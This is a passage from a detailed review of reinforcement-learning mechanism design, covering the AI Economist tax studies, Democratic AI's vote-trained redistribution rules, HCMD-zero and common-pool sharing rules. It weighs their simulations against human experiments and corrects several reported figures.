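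But the 16% figure probably overstates the trained designer's advantage. The Saez formula maximises a weighted sum of payoffs, not equality times productivity. It also needs a value for the elasticity, which Zheng and colleagues estimated in 2020 from the agents' recent incomes and tax rates. For the 2022 version, they tried many values and used whichever worked best. In the four-agent economy that was about 3, while a standard regression gave 0.87. The table shows the trained designer's lead over this stronger version of the formula.

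| Objective | Lead with 4 agents | Lead with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted sum of payoffs | 8% | 2% |

The second row is the fairer comparison because the formula and the designer are aimed at similar goals there. The lead is real but small with ten agents. *Taxation With Vector Representation*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Brandeis University economist Blake LeBaron said a model with four workers is not nearly complex enough to simulate a real economy.

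### Tax gaming

The agents also found a legal way to pay less tax by alternating between high-income and low-income years. This works when marginal rates fall as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 20% on anything above. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 coins in total tax. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 70.

The agents gamed both the Saez schedule and the learned one, but not the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income. Agents that followed fixed rules would not have done this, and a designer trained on them would have overestimated its revenue. The learned schedule still raised the most revenue, even though it lost more as gaming increased. The simulated economy leaves out tax evasion because the agents cannot hide income.

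### The test on Mechanical Turk

The 2020 version included an experiment with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Zheng and colleagues recruited from a pool of about 300 people in the US who had already practised the game. Groups of four played four five-minute episodes in random order, one under each tax system: no tax, the US federal schedule, the Saez schedule and the learned schedule. Each player received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, at 6 cents per unit of payoff. Players earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

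The game differed from the simulation. Players could not trade, because none of the trading interfaces Zheng and colleagues tried was usable enough. Moving and collecting took no effort, and building took 50% more to compensate. A display showed players how many more houses they could profitably build. People produced less than the agents, so Zheng and colleagues divided the bracket limits by three to keep all the brackets in use.

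They chose which schedule to test, though they did not retrain the designer. They picked the "Camelback", which had higher rates than the other systems on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, before the rescaling. It came from a group of learned schedules that had matched or beaten the benchmarks in simulation. They mention that schedules from more random designers had transferred less well, which suggests they had tried some of those on people first.

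The experiment ran in two batches. Zheng and colleagues dropped episodes that produced fewer than 1,000 coins, a shortfall caused mainly by connection problems and inactive players.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes run | 57 | 68 |
| Episodes kept | 51 | 60 |
| People in the episodes kept | 58 | 51 |
| Groups | Could change between episodes | Fixed for all four episodes |
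| Outcome reported | Equality times productivity | Payoffs weighted towards poorer players |
| Result for the learned schedule | Similar to Saez and US federal, significantly better than no tax | 42, against 24 to 37 for the other three, all significant |

In tests with people, the designer kept its lead on weighted payoffs but not its 16% lead over the Saez formula on the objective it was trained for. In their review, Tacchetti and colleagues call the human results "somewhat equivocal" and note that they appeared only in an earlier version of the paper. The 2022 version contains no human test. David Parkes co-wrote both the review and the AI Economist paper.

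The statistics are another reason for caution. In the first batch, Zheng and colleagues compared tax systems player by player, but equality times productivity is a single number for a whole group. Four players in the same episode therefore supply only one result, and counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the second batch they avoided this by comparing groups, but the 68 episodes, at four per group, came from only 17 groups.

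Even a clear win for the learned schedule would have been weak evidence that the simulation was right. Much of the schedule's advantage came from trade between skilled and unskilled agents, and the human players could not trade. The experiment also paid players bonuses according to the agents' payoff formula, so it could not show whether that formula describes what people want from work. Players often pursued the payoff less competently than the agents did. Some used their houses to block others from resources or trap them in corners, which the agents had not learned to do.

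### High rates and low-income subsidies

Tacchetti and colleagues object more broadly that agents who don't behave like people will lead the designer to implausible policies. They say the AI Economist's marginal rates were above 50% at all income levels and reached 80% for people on lower incomes, which they call regressive and unlikely to be politically acceptable. The 2020 version, by contrast, emphasises that the learned schedule gave low earners larger net subsidies than the alternatives did.

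Both descriptions can be true of one schedule, because a marginal rate differs from the total amount a person pays or receives. The table shows a made-up schedule that taxes the first 50 coins at 80% and everything above that at 50%, then shares the revenue equally among four workers.

| Income | Tax | Equal share | Net change | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 100 | +80 | 105 |
| 50 | 40 | 100 | +60 | 110 |
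| 150 | 90 | 100 | +10 | 160 |
| 470 | 250 | 100 | −150 | 320 |

The poorest worker faces the highest marginal rate and also receives the largest net subsidy. The high rate still gives her little reason to earn more. She keeps 40% of each extra coin in an economy of four, because a quarter of her own tax comes back to her, but she would keep only 20% in a large country. Rates learned with four agents therefore discourage work less in the simulation than they would in a real country.

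But the review's figures do not match the paper's description of its main economy. In the four-agent version from 2022, Zheng and colleagues report the highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and low rates on incomes from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Tacchetti and colleagues do not say which schedule they mean. It may be the one for the one-step economy, where an elasticity of 0.4 makes rates above 50% unsurprising. At that elasticity, the Saez formula gives 50% in the example above, or 60% if α is 1 instead of 1.5.

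The project has no single recommended schedule. Repeated runs in the same setting produced similar rates, but changing the map, the number of agents or the objective changed them greatly. On one map, only some agents could reach both wood and stone. The rates on incomes between 204 and 510 coins were lower than those on incomes up to 84 when the two most skilled agents were in that group, and higher when they were not. Zheng and colleagues cannot explain these patterns intuitively and regard them as evidence that the method adapts. Because the rates depend so much on the setting, a government would also need to know which simulated economy resembled its own.

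The agents might respond to a high tax rate differently from real workers, which is a more serious problem than the high rates themselves. They may follow from an objective that values equality highly, and the Saez formula can also produce them, so high rates alone do not show that the agents are unrealistic. Tacchetti and colleagues note that optimal rates in other work range from about 20% to 80%, depending on the assumed elasticity. The simulation also has no voters, so it cannot show whether voters would accept a tax.

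Zheng and colleagues argue that their framework avoids the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that data gathered under old policies do not show how people will behave under new ones. Their agents adapt to each new policy, but only through the actions and payoffs that the researchers gave them. The agents cannot learn a new skill, move abroad or resent a tax as unfair. Zheng and colleagues defend assuming that people respond rationally to taxes because the stakes are high and people face the decision repeatedly, but they also say their conclusions are not meant for real economies.

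### The pandemic follow-up

The same group then applied the method to the US response to COVID-19, using a simulation fitted to real data, in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021). The participants were the simulated governments of the 50 states and Washington, DC, which chose how strict their restrictions should be. The designer was the federal government, which chose direct payments of up to $55 per person per day. Each government pursued a weighted balance of fewer deaths and higher economic output.

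The learned policies imposed stricter rules early and relaxed them sooner. In simulation, they led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment than the real policies. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments were better off. Federal payments averaged $35 billion, compared with $630 billion under the real policies. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight the federal government placed on health relative to the economy, payments rose to $4.4 trillion, so the recommended budget depended heavily on a value judgement. The gains held under most changes to the assumed effects of restrictions on infections and jobs, but not under the most extreme combinations.

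Trott and colleagues fitted the simulation to data from 2020, and when they gave it the policies that governments adopted, it tracked deaths and unemployment well into 2021. This comparison tests the disease and employment models, but not the simulation's assumption that larger federal payments make states more willing to accept unemployment and impose stricter rules. The federal designer relied on that assumption whenever it used payments to influence states.

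## Redistribution rules trained on imitated players and put to a vote

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used people's recorded choices to model the players and their votes to score the designer's rule. In the AI Economist, researchers had written both the payoff that the agents pursued and the score that the designer maximised. To test how much the human data mattered, Koster and colleagues also trained a second rule on reward-maximising players and had real people choose between the two rules.

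### The investment game

Four players play ten rounds. In each round, every player receives an endowment of coins and privately decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. One player, the "head", always receives an endowment of 10 coins. The other three, the "tail" players, each receive the same endowment, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group.

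Koster and colleagues started from three rules based on ideas in political philosophy. If player *i* contributes *c*ᵢ coins out of an endowment of *e*ᵢ, and the group contributes *C* in total, the payouts are:

- strict egalitarian: 1.6*C* / 4
- libertarian: 1.6*c*ᵢ
- liberal egalitarian: 1.6*C* × (*c*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ) / Σⱼ(*c*ⱼ/*e*ⱼ)

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards players for the fraction of their endowment they contribute, so giving 2 coins out of 4 counts as much as giving 5 out of 10. Suppose four players have endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute 5, 4, 2 and 0. The fund receives 11 coins and grows to 17.6.

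| Player | Contribution | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5 of 10 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Tail 1 | 4 of 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Tail 2 | 2 of 4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Tail 3 | 0 of 4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Players also keep whatever they did not contribute. Under the strict egalitarian rule, the third tail player therefore finishes the round with 8.4 coins, nearly twice as many as the tail player who gave everything. A contributed coin returns only 0.4 coins to its owner under this rule, and in an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over the rounds. Under the libertarian rule, a contributed coin returns 1.6 coins to its owner, and contributions rose. However, the head player can invest the most, so they gain the most.

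The liberal egalitarian rule has a different weakness, which is that the head player can end up with less than she started with even when everyone contributes everything. In the example, the fund would grow to 35.2 coins and each of the four players would receive 8.8, so the head player would have done better to keep her 10. If the tail players had endowments of 6, she would receive 11.2, more than she put in. In the experiment, tail players in unequal groups soon learned to contribute more under this rule, while the head player's contributions stayed flat.

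### Virtual players and simulated votes

Each virtual player was a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier rounds. It produced a probability for each number of coins the player might contribute next. Koster and colleagues fitted it to the pilot records of people playing under various rules. They then checked its predictions on 384 new people, some in groups with endowments missing from the training data.

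Virtual players also had to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was her payout relative to her endowment. If *R* is the sum of this ratio over ten rounds, a virtual player preferred rule A to rule B with probability

*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−1.4(*R*ᴬ − *R*ᴮ)])

A tail player with an endowment of 4 has an 80% chance of voting for the more generous rule if it gives them an extra 4 coins over the whole game. For the same 4 coins, the head player has only a 64% chance. A designer who wants votes therefore has reason to favour tail players, because there are three of them and each of their votes takes fewer coins to win.

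The designer was another neural network, which took the current round's endowments and contributions as input and set each player's share of the fund. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave it no memory, which made the finished rule easier to describe and prevented it from tracking any player's history. To find a strong opponent for it, they ran a simulated tournament between rules that blended the three above in different proportions. The pure liberal egalitarian rule won, so they trained the designer against it.

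The learned rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their endowment. When endowments were equal, it rewarded generous contributions more than proportionally. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that this helped people learn the best strategy faster, since they had to work out the rule from experience.

### The vote among real players

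New groups of four first played a practice game with equal sharing. They then played one game under the learned rule and one under a rival rule, in an order that varied between groups. The rules were presented as the decisions of two referees. Each player voted for the referee she wanted for a final, paid game. Each referee's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against her preference.

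| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule | Average forecast from virtual players |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 54.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 51.5% |

The forecasts are simple averages over five endowment settings, which the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* lists separately. The simulation ranked the three rival rules correctly, and the learned rule did slightly better with people than with virtual players. The size of the forecast leads is less informative because it depends on how steep Koster and colleagues made the voting formula.

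The 54.5% figure also needs a small correction. The published total for that contest is 1,744 votes, but the preprint's breakdown adds up to 1,768, which matches the number of participants and gives 53.8%.

The forecasts were much less accurate for individual settings. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the virtual players predicted nearly the same narrow win everywhere:

| Tail endowment | Forecast share | Real share |
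|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

In the two most unequal settings combined, the learned rule received 47.4% of the votes, and Koster and colleagues found no reliable preference. A designer who cared mainly about very unequal groups could not have predicted this from the simulation. Some of the variation in vote share is probably noise. When all endowments are 10, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, yet the learned rule won 59.9% of the votes against one and 64.5% against the other.

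Koster and colleagues also recruited 61 people who had played before to act as referees, trained them for up to an hour with virtual players and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, the learned rule won 62.4% of the votes against them. The human referees were less willing to give the head player a low payout, and they gave tail players too little credit for contributing a large part of a small endowment. But they had practised on only three full games and a shorter refresher, while the network had trained on millions of games.

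### Virtual players against rational players

These rivals were all either simple formulas or people with little training, so beating them does not show that the human data were necessary. A designer trained on purely self-interested players might have found an equally popular rule. Experiment 3 tested this by changing only how the simulated players chose their contributions during training.

The "rational players" used no recorded contributions. Each began with a random level of generosity *g* and contributed *e* / (1 + exp(−*g*)) coins, which is half her endowment when *g* is 0. After each round she adjusted her generosity in whichever direction would have raised her own return, assuming that the others would not change:

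*g* ← *g* + α ∂(payout + coins kept)/∂*g*

The learning rate α varied from player to player. To make this calculation, the players needed to know exactly how the rule worked. They voted by the same formula as the virtual players, so the second designer still benefited from human data about votes, and the experiment isolates the value of human data about contributions.

Then 736 people played under both learned rules, and 57.2% preferred the one trained on virtual players. In unequal groups, the other rule paid out mainly to the tail players, who held three of the four votes, and neglected the head player. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and the fund shrank because they had the most coins to invest. The group earned significantly less overall, and the tail players whom the rule favoured were worse off too.

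Koster and colleagues do not explain why the simulated head players failed to expose this problem during training, but how those players learned may explain it. A rational player compares its current contribution only with slightly larger or smaller ones. If contributing an extra coin still earns slightly more than it costs, the player keeps contributing, even if it would earn much more by contributing nothing. A real head player can try giving nothing for a round and compare the results. She may also resent a referee who hands her investment to others. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since the rational players differed from people in knowledge, learning and motives all at once.

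The preprint's breakdown by endowment makes the advantage of human data look less general than the overall figure does:

| Tail endowment | Votes for the rule trained on virtual players |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55.4% |
| 4 | 51.4% |
| 6 | 66.7% |
| 8 | 64.5% |
| 10 | 47.9% |

Almost all of the lead came from groups with tail endowments of 6 or 8, where the share was 65.5%, compared with 51.6% in the other three settings combined. With equal endowments, the two rules performed nearly identically, and Koster and colleagues conclude that rational models may describe people well when everyone starts from the same position. The rule trained on virtual players also had problems in the most unequal groups, as its results against the liberal egalitarian rule show.

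The result is good evidence against this particular model of self-interest, but a better model might have closed the gap. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied Clean Up, a game in which some members of a group must do work that benefits everyone. Human groups succeeded when players could recognise one another and track reputations, but failed when everyone was anonymous. Reinforcement-learning agents with a model of reputation showed the same difference and, like people, solved the problem by taking turns. Hughes and colleagues did not optimise a rule against these agents, which would have been a harder test of them.

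### A rule trained without human data

The strongest case against needing human data comes from the same laboratory and uses nearly the same game. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a redistribution rule entirely on simulated players who adjusted their contributions to raise their own returns. The players take ten learning steps in an inner loop, and the designer adjusts the rule in an outer loop to maximise their total earnings over all ten. The designer calculates how each change to the rule would affect that total by differentiating through all ten steps, whereas Yang and colleagues' method looks one step ahead.

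The designer aimed to maximize the group's total return, which equals the players' endowments plus 0.6 times their contributions, no matter how the rule divides the fund. The designer therefore only had to get people to contribute. In theory the libertarian rule already does this, since a player gets back 1.6 coins for every coin she contributes. Another rule can beat it only by getting players to contribute fully sooner. In simulation, the learned rule produced higher total returns than the libertarian, liberal egalitarian, equal and random rules.

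Balaguer and colleagues then tested the rules on 236 groups of people with endowments in the ratio 10 : 5 : 4 : 3. The learned rule again did best, and they report that its performance was consistent with the simulation. The evidence is weaker than in Democratic AI because they give no significance test and discarded 39% of the responses, as the software had filled in random moves for people who dropped out. They also did not compare the rule with one trained on human data.

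The two studies are easier to reconcile given their different objectives. In the Good Shepherd's human test, the head player held 45% of the coins, so maximizing the fund depended heavily on keeping her contributing. In Democratic AI, she had one vote in four whatever her endowment, and the designer would favor the other players at her expense if the fund survived in simulation. An error about how head players respond therefore did more damage when votes were the goal. Simulated self-interested players may be good enough for finding a rule that makes contributing profitable, but much less reliable for predicting how unfavorable a rule can be to someone before she withdraws.

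Training on simulated players has also transferred to larger groups. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner on simulated players to recommend who should be connected to whom in a network of 16. In each of 15 rounds, a player could pay a small amount for every neighbour to give each of them a larger benefit. Players could refuse the planner's recommendations. By the last round, 77.7% of real players were cooperating under the trained planner, compared with 42.8% in networks that never changed and 61.2% under a hand-written policy that followed the established strategy of separating cooperators from defectors. The trained planner had learned a different strategy in simulation: it moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators.

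### Player models that go out of date

Even with human data, Koster and colleagues still faced the circular problem that a designer needs records of how people behave under a good rule before she has found one. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, addressed this by collecting data repeatedly. They began with a random redistribution rule and went through the following steps:

1. Groups of four people play two games under the current rule and vote for the game they preferred.
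2. Virtual players learn to imitate all the contributions and votes collected so far.
3. The designer improves the rule by competing for virtual players' votes against a copy of itself.
4. The improved rule goes to a new set of groups, and the process starts again.

In the first step, the players voted between two games without knowing that both used the same rule. Their votes are still useful, because people make different choices each time and one game usually turns out better than the other. From many such votes, a model can learn which outcomes people prefer without a researcher having to write a voting formula or supply a rival rule.

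The hypothetical ride-hailing platform shows how refitting helps. Its simulator, fitted to bonuses of up to $2, recommends $5, but a trial at $5 produces 12 extra hours instead of the forecast 20. The platform then refits the simulator by drawing a straight line between the 8 hours at $2 and the 12 hours at $5. The refitted simulator recommends $3, which is the best bonus. A trial at $3 produces 12 hours, compared with a forecast of a little over 9, and the next refit recommends $3 again. The platform finds the best bonus after two trials because it collected data at the bonuses its own optimiser recommended.

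Balaguer and colleagues ran seven rounds with 1,656 people, with 42 to 101 groups per round. They tested each round's virtual players on the data from every other round to measure how quickly the models went out of date. Predictions of contributions and votes got steadily worse on later data. People's behavior changed as the rule changed, and a model fitted only at the start would not have captured this change.

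More training steps per round let the designer change the rule further, but it then relies on virtual players far outside the data they were trained on. With fewer steps, the search needs more rounds and more people. Balaguer and colleagues used 2,000 updates in each of the first six rounds and 10,000 in the last. They stopped when new versions of the rule no longer gained many votes against older ones, though they judged this with virtual players too.

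In a new test with people, the final rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* < 0.06). It closely resembled the Democratic AI rule, in that both were broadly liberal egalitarian but treated head players harshly if they contributed too little. HCMD-zero did not find a clearly better rule, so the gain from repeated refitting in this game was mainly that it reached a similar rule with fewer than half as many people in its training data and much less help from researchers.

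Democratic AI was also less static than the comparison suggests. Balaguer and colleagues write that it modelled participants once and assumed that their strategies did not depend on the mechanism. But its virtual players did respond to payouts, and according to the preprint, the pilot data included games under earlier versions of the learned rule. Koster and colleagues had already repeated the cycle of collecting data, modelling players and training the rule, though informally. HCMD-zero made this a fixed procedure and measured the drift.

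Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting such a search from a rule that is optimal for rational players instead of a random one. That would combine the two approaches, since self-interested agents would supply a reasonable first rule without human data and people would then correct it. The equal-endowment result suggests that this would work well in some settings, but in groups with unequal endowments the first correction would have to be large.

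### Majorities and limits on use

A designer that maximises votes can win by taking from a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this "tyranny of the majority" but say it was less of a concern in their game because the minority was the best-endowed player. They suggest adding terms to the objective that protect minorities, as laws often do. That player could also make everyone else poorer by no longer contributing, a form of protection many minorities lack. If the majority did not need a group's cooperation, the group would have no such leverage, and maximising votes would still mean exploiting it, even with a simulation that predicted its behaviour perfectly.

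Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling the method democratic. They describe it as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also requires leadership, organised groups and public debate. People may change their minds during a debate, but a designer that adds up votes treats their preferences as fixed. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the Democratic AI researchers, later accepted that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy.

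Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and present the method as a way to develop policies, with elected representatives deciding whether to adopt them. Their players did not know that a machine had designed one of the rules, so the votes do not show whether people would accept a rule they knew came from a machine. Research by Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan, summarised by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), suggests that people may even prefer an algorithm to a human for redistributing money. Participants accepted decisions that followed a recognisable principle of fairness, even one they did not share, but reacted strongly against decisions that followed none. People might therefore accept or reject a learned rule that mixes several principles, depending on how well they understand it.

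Telling people that their choices will train the next version of a rule may also lead them to play strategically to influence it. Head players, for example, could hold back during data collection so that the designer learns to offer them more. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that these methods do not guarantee protection against such behaviour.

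## Common-pool sharing rules tested on people

In the investment game, players received new coins every round, so low contributions in one round did not leave them with less to invest in the next. But in a fishery, a forest or an endowment, what people take today reduces what is left to share tomorrow. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a designer to manage a common pool of this kind. Several of these researchers had worked on Democratic AI, and they again used virtual players, but this designer maximised the players' earnings instead of their votes. They also tested the virtual players' predictions on a hand-written rule that was not in the training data.

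### The game

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 coins and cannot hold more. In each round, the designer offers every player some of the coins, or none. Each player returns as many as she likes and keeps the rest. Returned coins grow by 40% on their way back into the pool. If player *i* receives *e*ᵢ coins and returns *c*ᵢ, a pool of *R* coins becomes

*R*′ = min(200, *R* − Σ*e*ᵢ + 1.4 Σ*c*ᵢ)

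The game lasts 40 rounds, a number the players did not know, and an empty pool never recovers.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, shows one round as a player would see it. Each of the four players receives 50 coins from a full pool of 200, and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned coins grow to 58.8, so the pool falls from 200 to 58.8.

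The pool stays full if players return about 71% of what they receive, because 0.714 × 1.4 is roughly 1. At that rate, they keep a total of about 57 coins a round, or nearly 2,300 over the whole game. If they all keep everything in the first round, they share 200 coins and the game ends.

### Equal and proportional shares

For comparison, Koster and colleagues wrote a family of simple rules that share out the whole pool:

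*e*ᵢ = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*ᵢ/Σⱼ*c*ⱼ

Here *c*ᵢ is what player *i* returned in the previous round. In the first round, all players are offered the same amount. After that, a weight *w* of 1 gives everyone the same amount, while a weight of 0 gives players coins in proportion to what they returned. The table shows what three of these rules would offer after the round above.

| Player | Returned | Equal (*w* = 1) | Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | Proportional (*w* = 0) |
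|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

Equal shares encourage free riding for the same reason the strict egalitarian rule did in the investment game. A player who returns a coin gets back only 0.35 coins in the next round, so each player does better in the short run by letting the others refill the pool.

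Proportional shares remove this temptation while the pool is below its limit, much as the libertarian rule did. But a player who returns nothing in one round, whether from greed or carelessness, receives nothing in the next and so has nothing to return, which shuts her out for the rest of the game. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap. In one of their simulated games, three players dropped out early and the fourth kept the pool going alone.

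### The learned rule

The designer was a neural network that took as input the size of the pool and each player's latest offer and return. It also had a memory of earlier rounds and could leave some coins in the pool. Koster and colleagues trained it on virtual players to maximise the total number of coins the players kept over 40 rounds, with no term for equality in its objective.

When the pool was low, the trained designer favoured players who had returned a lot and often offered the others nothing. These exclusions usually lasted one to five rounds before a generous offer brought the player back. As the pool grew, the offers became more equal. To check that the designer was reacting to the pool, Koster and colleagues gave it false readings in games with virtual players. Its offers were about as unequal as under proportional sharing when the reading was 90% too low, and became more equal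 when the reading was too high.

Excluding free riders while coins are scarce leaves the pool to the players most likely to refill it. Waiting until the pool is large also makes it worthwhile to bring the free riders back. In simulation, players who came back too early received offers too small for them to take part properly.

Koster and colleagues also suggest that the designer's offers encourage people to return more, because the offers were most strongly related to what players returned in the same round. This evidence is weak because players cannot return more than they receive, so larger offers would tend to go with larger returns anyway.

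### Experiment 1

In the first experiment, 160 groups of four people played the game, 40 groups under each rule.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that kept all four players | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | probably 55% | just over 0.2 |

Koster and colleagues report that players earned about 150% more under the learned rule than under proportional sharing, the best of the other three rules. Results varied a lot between groups. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen group under the learned rule earned more than one under proportional sharing about 71% of the time. Inequality was even lower under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because nobody earned much.

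The learned rule kept the pool alive in 65% of games, compared with 60% for proportional sharing. The two rules differed more in how many people were still playing, though the exact figure for the learned rule is unclear. The paper says that all four players remained in 55% "of these", apparently meaning the 26 games that lasted. But no whole number of games out of 26 rounds to 55%, whereas 22 out of all 40 is exactly 55%, so the figure probably refers to all the games. If it does refer to the 26, the learned rule kept everyone in about 35% of all games, hardly more than the mixed rule did.

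Among games that lasted under the learned rule, those with higher total earnings were more equal. Under proportional sharing, higher earnings went with more inequality.

### A one-line version of the rule

Nobody could easily explain the trained network to the people playing under it, so Koster and colleagues looked for a formula that did roughly the same thing. They kept the formula for the hand-written rules but let the weight on equal sharing depend on the pool:

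*w* = (*R*/200)ᵏ

They tried about 100 values of *k* on the virtual players and kept the one that produced the highest earnings, *k* = 22. With an exponent this large, sharing is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

| Coins in the pool | Weight on equal sharing | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
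| 160 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0 |

After the example round, the pool holds 58.8 coins, so the two players who returned nothing are temporarily excluded. If the other two return everything they receive, the pool grows to 82, 115 and 161 coins and then reaches its limit. The free riders receive practically nothing for four rounds and then 50 coins each. The simple rule therefore reproduces the temporary exclusions without recording what each player did before the last round. This fits the finding that a version of the neural designer without memory performed only slightly worse than the full one.

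In Experiment 2, new groups played under the proportional rule, the simple rule (one line of arithmetic) or the learned rule (a neural network), with 40 groups per rule. Groups under the simple and learned rules both earned more than groups under the proportional rule, and their earnings did not differ significantly from each other. The simple rule also produced the most equal earnings. Forty groups per rule are too few to rule out a modest difference in earnings between the simple and learned rules, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer the learned rule.

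Simplifying a learned rule can make it more reliable. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained a neural designer for a network of 50 simulated individuals who share small pools with their neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. They then approximated the designer with a mixture of equal shares, proportional shares and a share for the individual at the centre of each pool. The weights depended on how rich the neighbourhood was and how many neighbours the central individual had. On new networks and in much longer runs than those used for training, the mixture kept cooperation high on all four types of network, while the neural designer's results deteriorated on two.

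Koster and colleagues' simple rule also helped in training. Seven of eight training runs succeeded when Oin and colleagues had the designer imitate this rule early on, along with equal and proportional sharing. None succeeded when the designer had only equal and proportional sharing to imitate.

But the two studies disagree on what to do when resources are scarce. On networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, Oin and colleagues' approximation put a weight of about 40% on equal sharing in the poorest neighbourhoods and at most 12% elsewhere. The rule for human players shares least equally when the pool is low. One likely reason for the difference is that individuals in the network game cannot cooperate once their resources fall below a threshold, so a poor neighbourhood needs some protection. Oin and colleagues used no human data, so their results do not show which approach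 people would respond to better in a network.

### How closely the virtual players matched people

Koster and colleagues attribute the learned rule's success to the accuracy of their virtual players. For every game in Experiment 1, they plotted total earnings, the Gini coefficient, the average number of active players and the round in which the pool ran out. Human and simulated results overlapped closely under all four rules. This is a harder test than matching averages, because the same rule could lead one group to a full pool and another to an empty one, and the simulation had to produce both outcomes. The virtual players reproduced the group-wide shifts that Tacchetti and colleagues warn about, though they were trained on games played under rules that could produce both outcomes.

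The match is less impressive for the equal, mixed and proportional rules because the training data included games with randomly chosen values of *w*. Even the learned rule was not entirely new to the simulator, since 234 of the 537 training games came from people playing under an earlier prototype of the neural designer. Koster and colleagues had also tried the final designer on some groups before Experiment 1, and first saw how well it worked in those trials. Experiment 1 used new people, so its estimate of earnings is still sound, but a designer that did well in simulation and badly with people might never have reached the experiment.

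They also chose the four virtual players partly because these produced high earnings under the hand-written rules and low earnings under random sharing, which is different from choosing the networks that best predict new people's choices. They judged the overlap from plots of group results, where errors about individual players can cancel out.

The simple rule was a better test because none of the training games had used it. The virtual players predicted that it would do very well and probably match the learned rule, and it did. The prediction held even though people in Experiment 2, unlike those in the training games, had read a short explanation of the rule.

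How far this result extends depends on how new the rule was to the virtual players. Their inputs are the current offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool, but not the rule itself. In any single round, the simple rule makes an offer that the old formula could also have made with some fixed *w*, and the training games covered the whole range from equal to proportional. The simple rule changes the order of these offers. With a fixed *w* above 0, everyone receives something as long as there are coins to share, and when *w* is 0, exclusion is permanent. Under the simple rule, a player can receive nothing for several rounds and then a large offer. Some training games under random sharing or the prototype may have contained similar sequences.

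The test therefore shows that the virtual players could handle familiar situations in a new order. This is evidence of fidelity, but it does not show that they could predict behaviour at payoffs no recorded player had faced. In the ride-hailing example, a similar test would be predicting the response to a bonus that switches between $1 and $2, when the trouble began at $5.

Koster and colleagues also used the virtual players to forecast longer games. In simulations of up to 1,000 rounds, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the learned rule, 105 under proportional sharing and 32 under equal sharing. In the preprint, they also varied the pool's growth rate and maximum size, and the learned rule did better when either was larger. No people played these versions, so the accuracy of these forecasts is unknown.

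### Higher earnings and lower ratings

As in HCMD-zero, Koster and colleagues next trained new virtual players on the enlarged dataset and used them to train a second designer. The dataset contained 990 games, including some played under the learned and simple rules. In Experiment 3, 80 groups played under the second designer and 80 under the simple rule.

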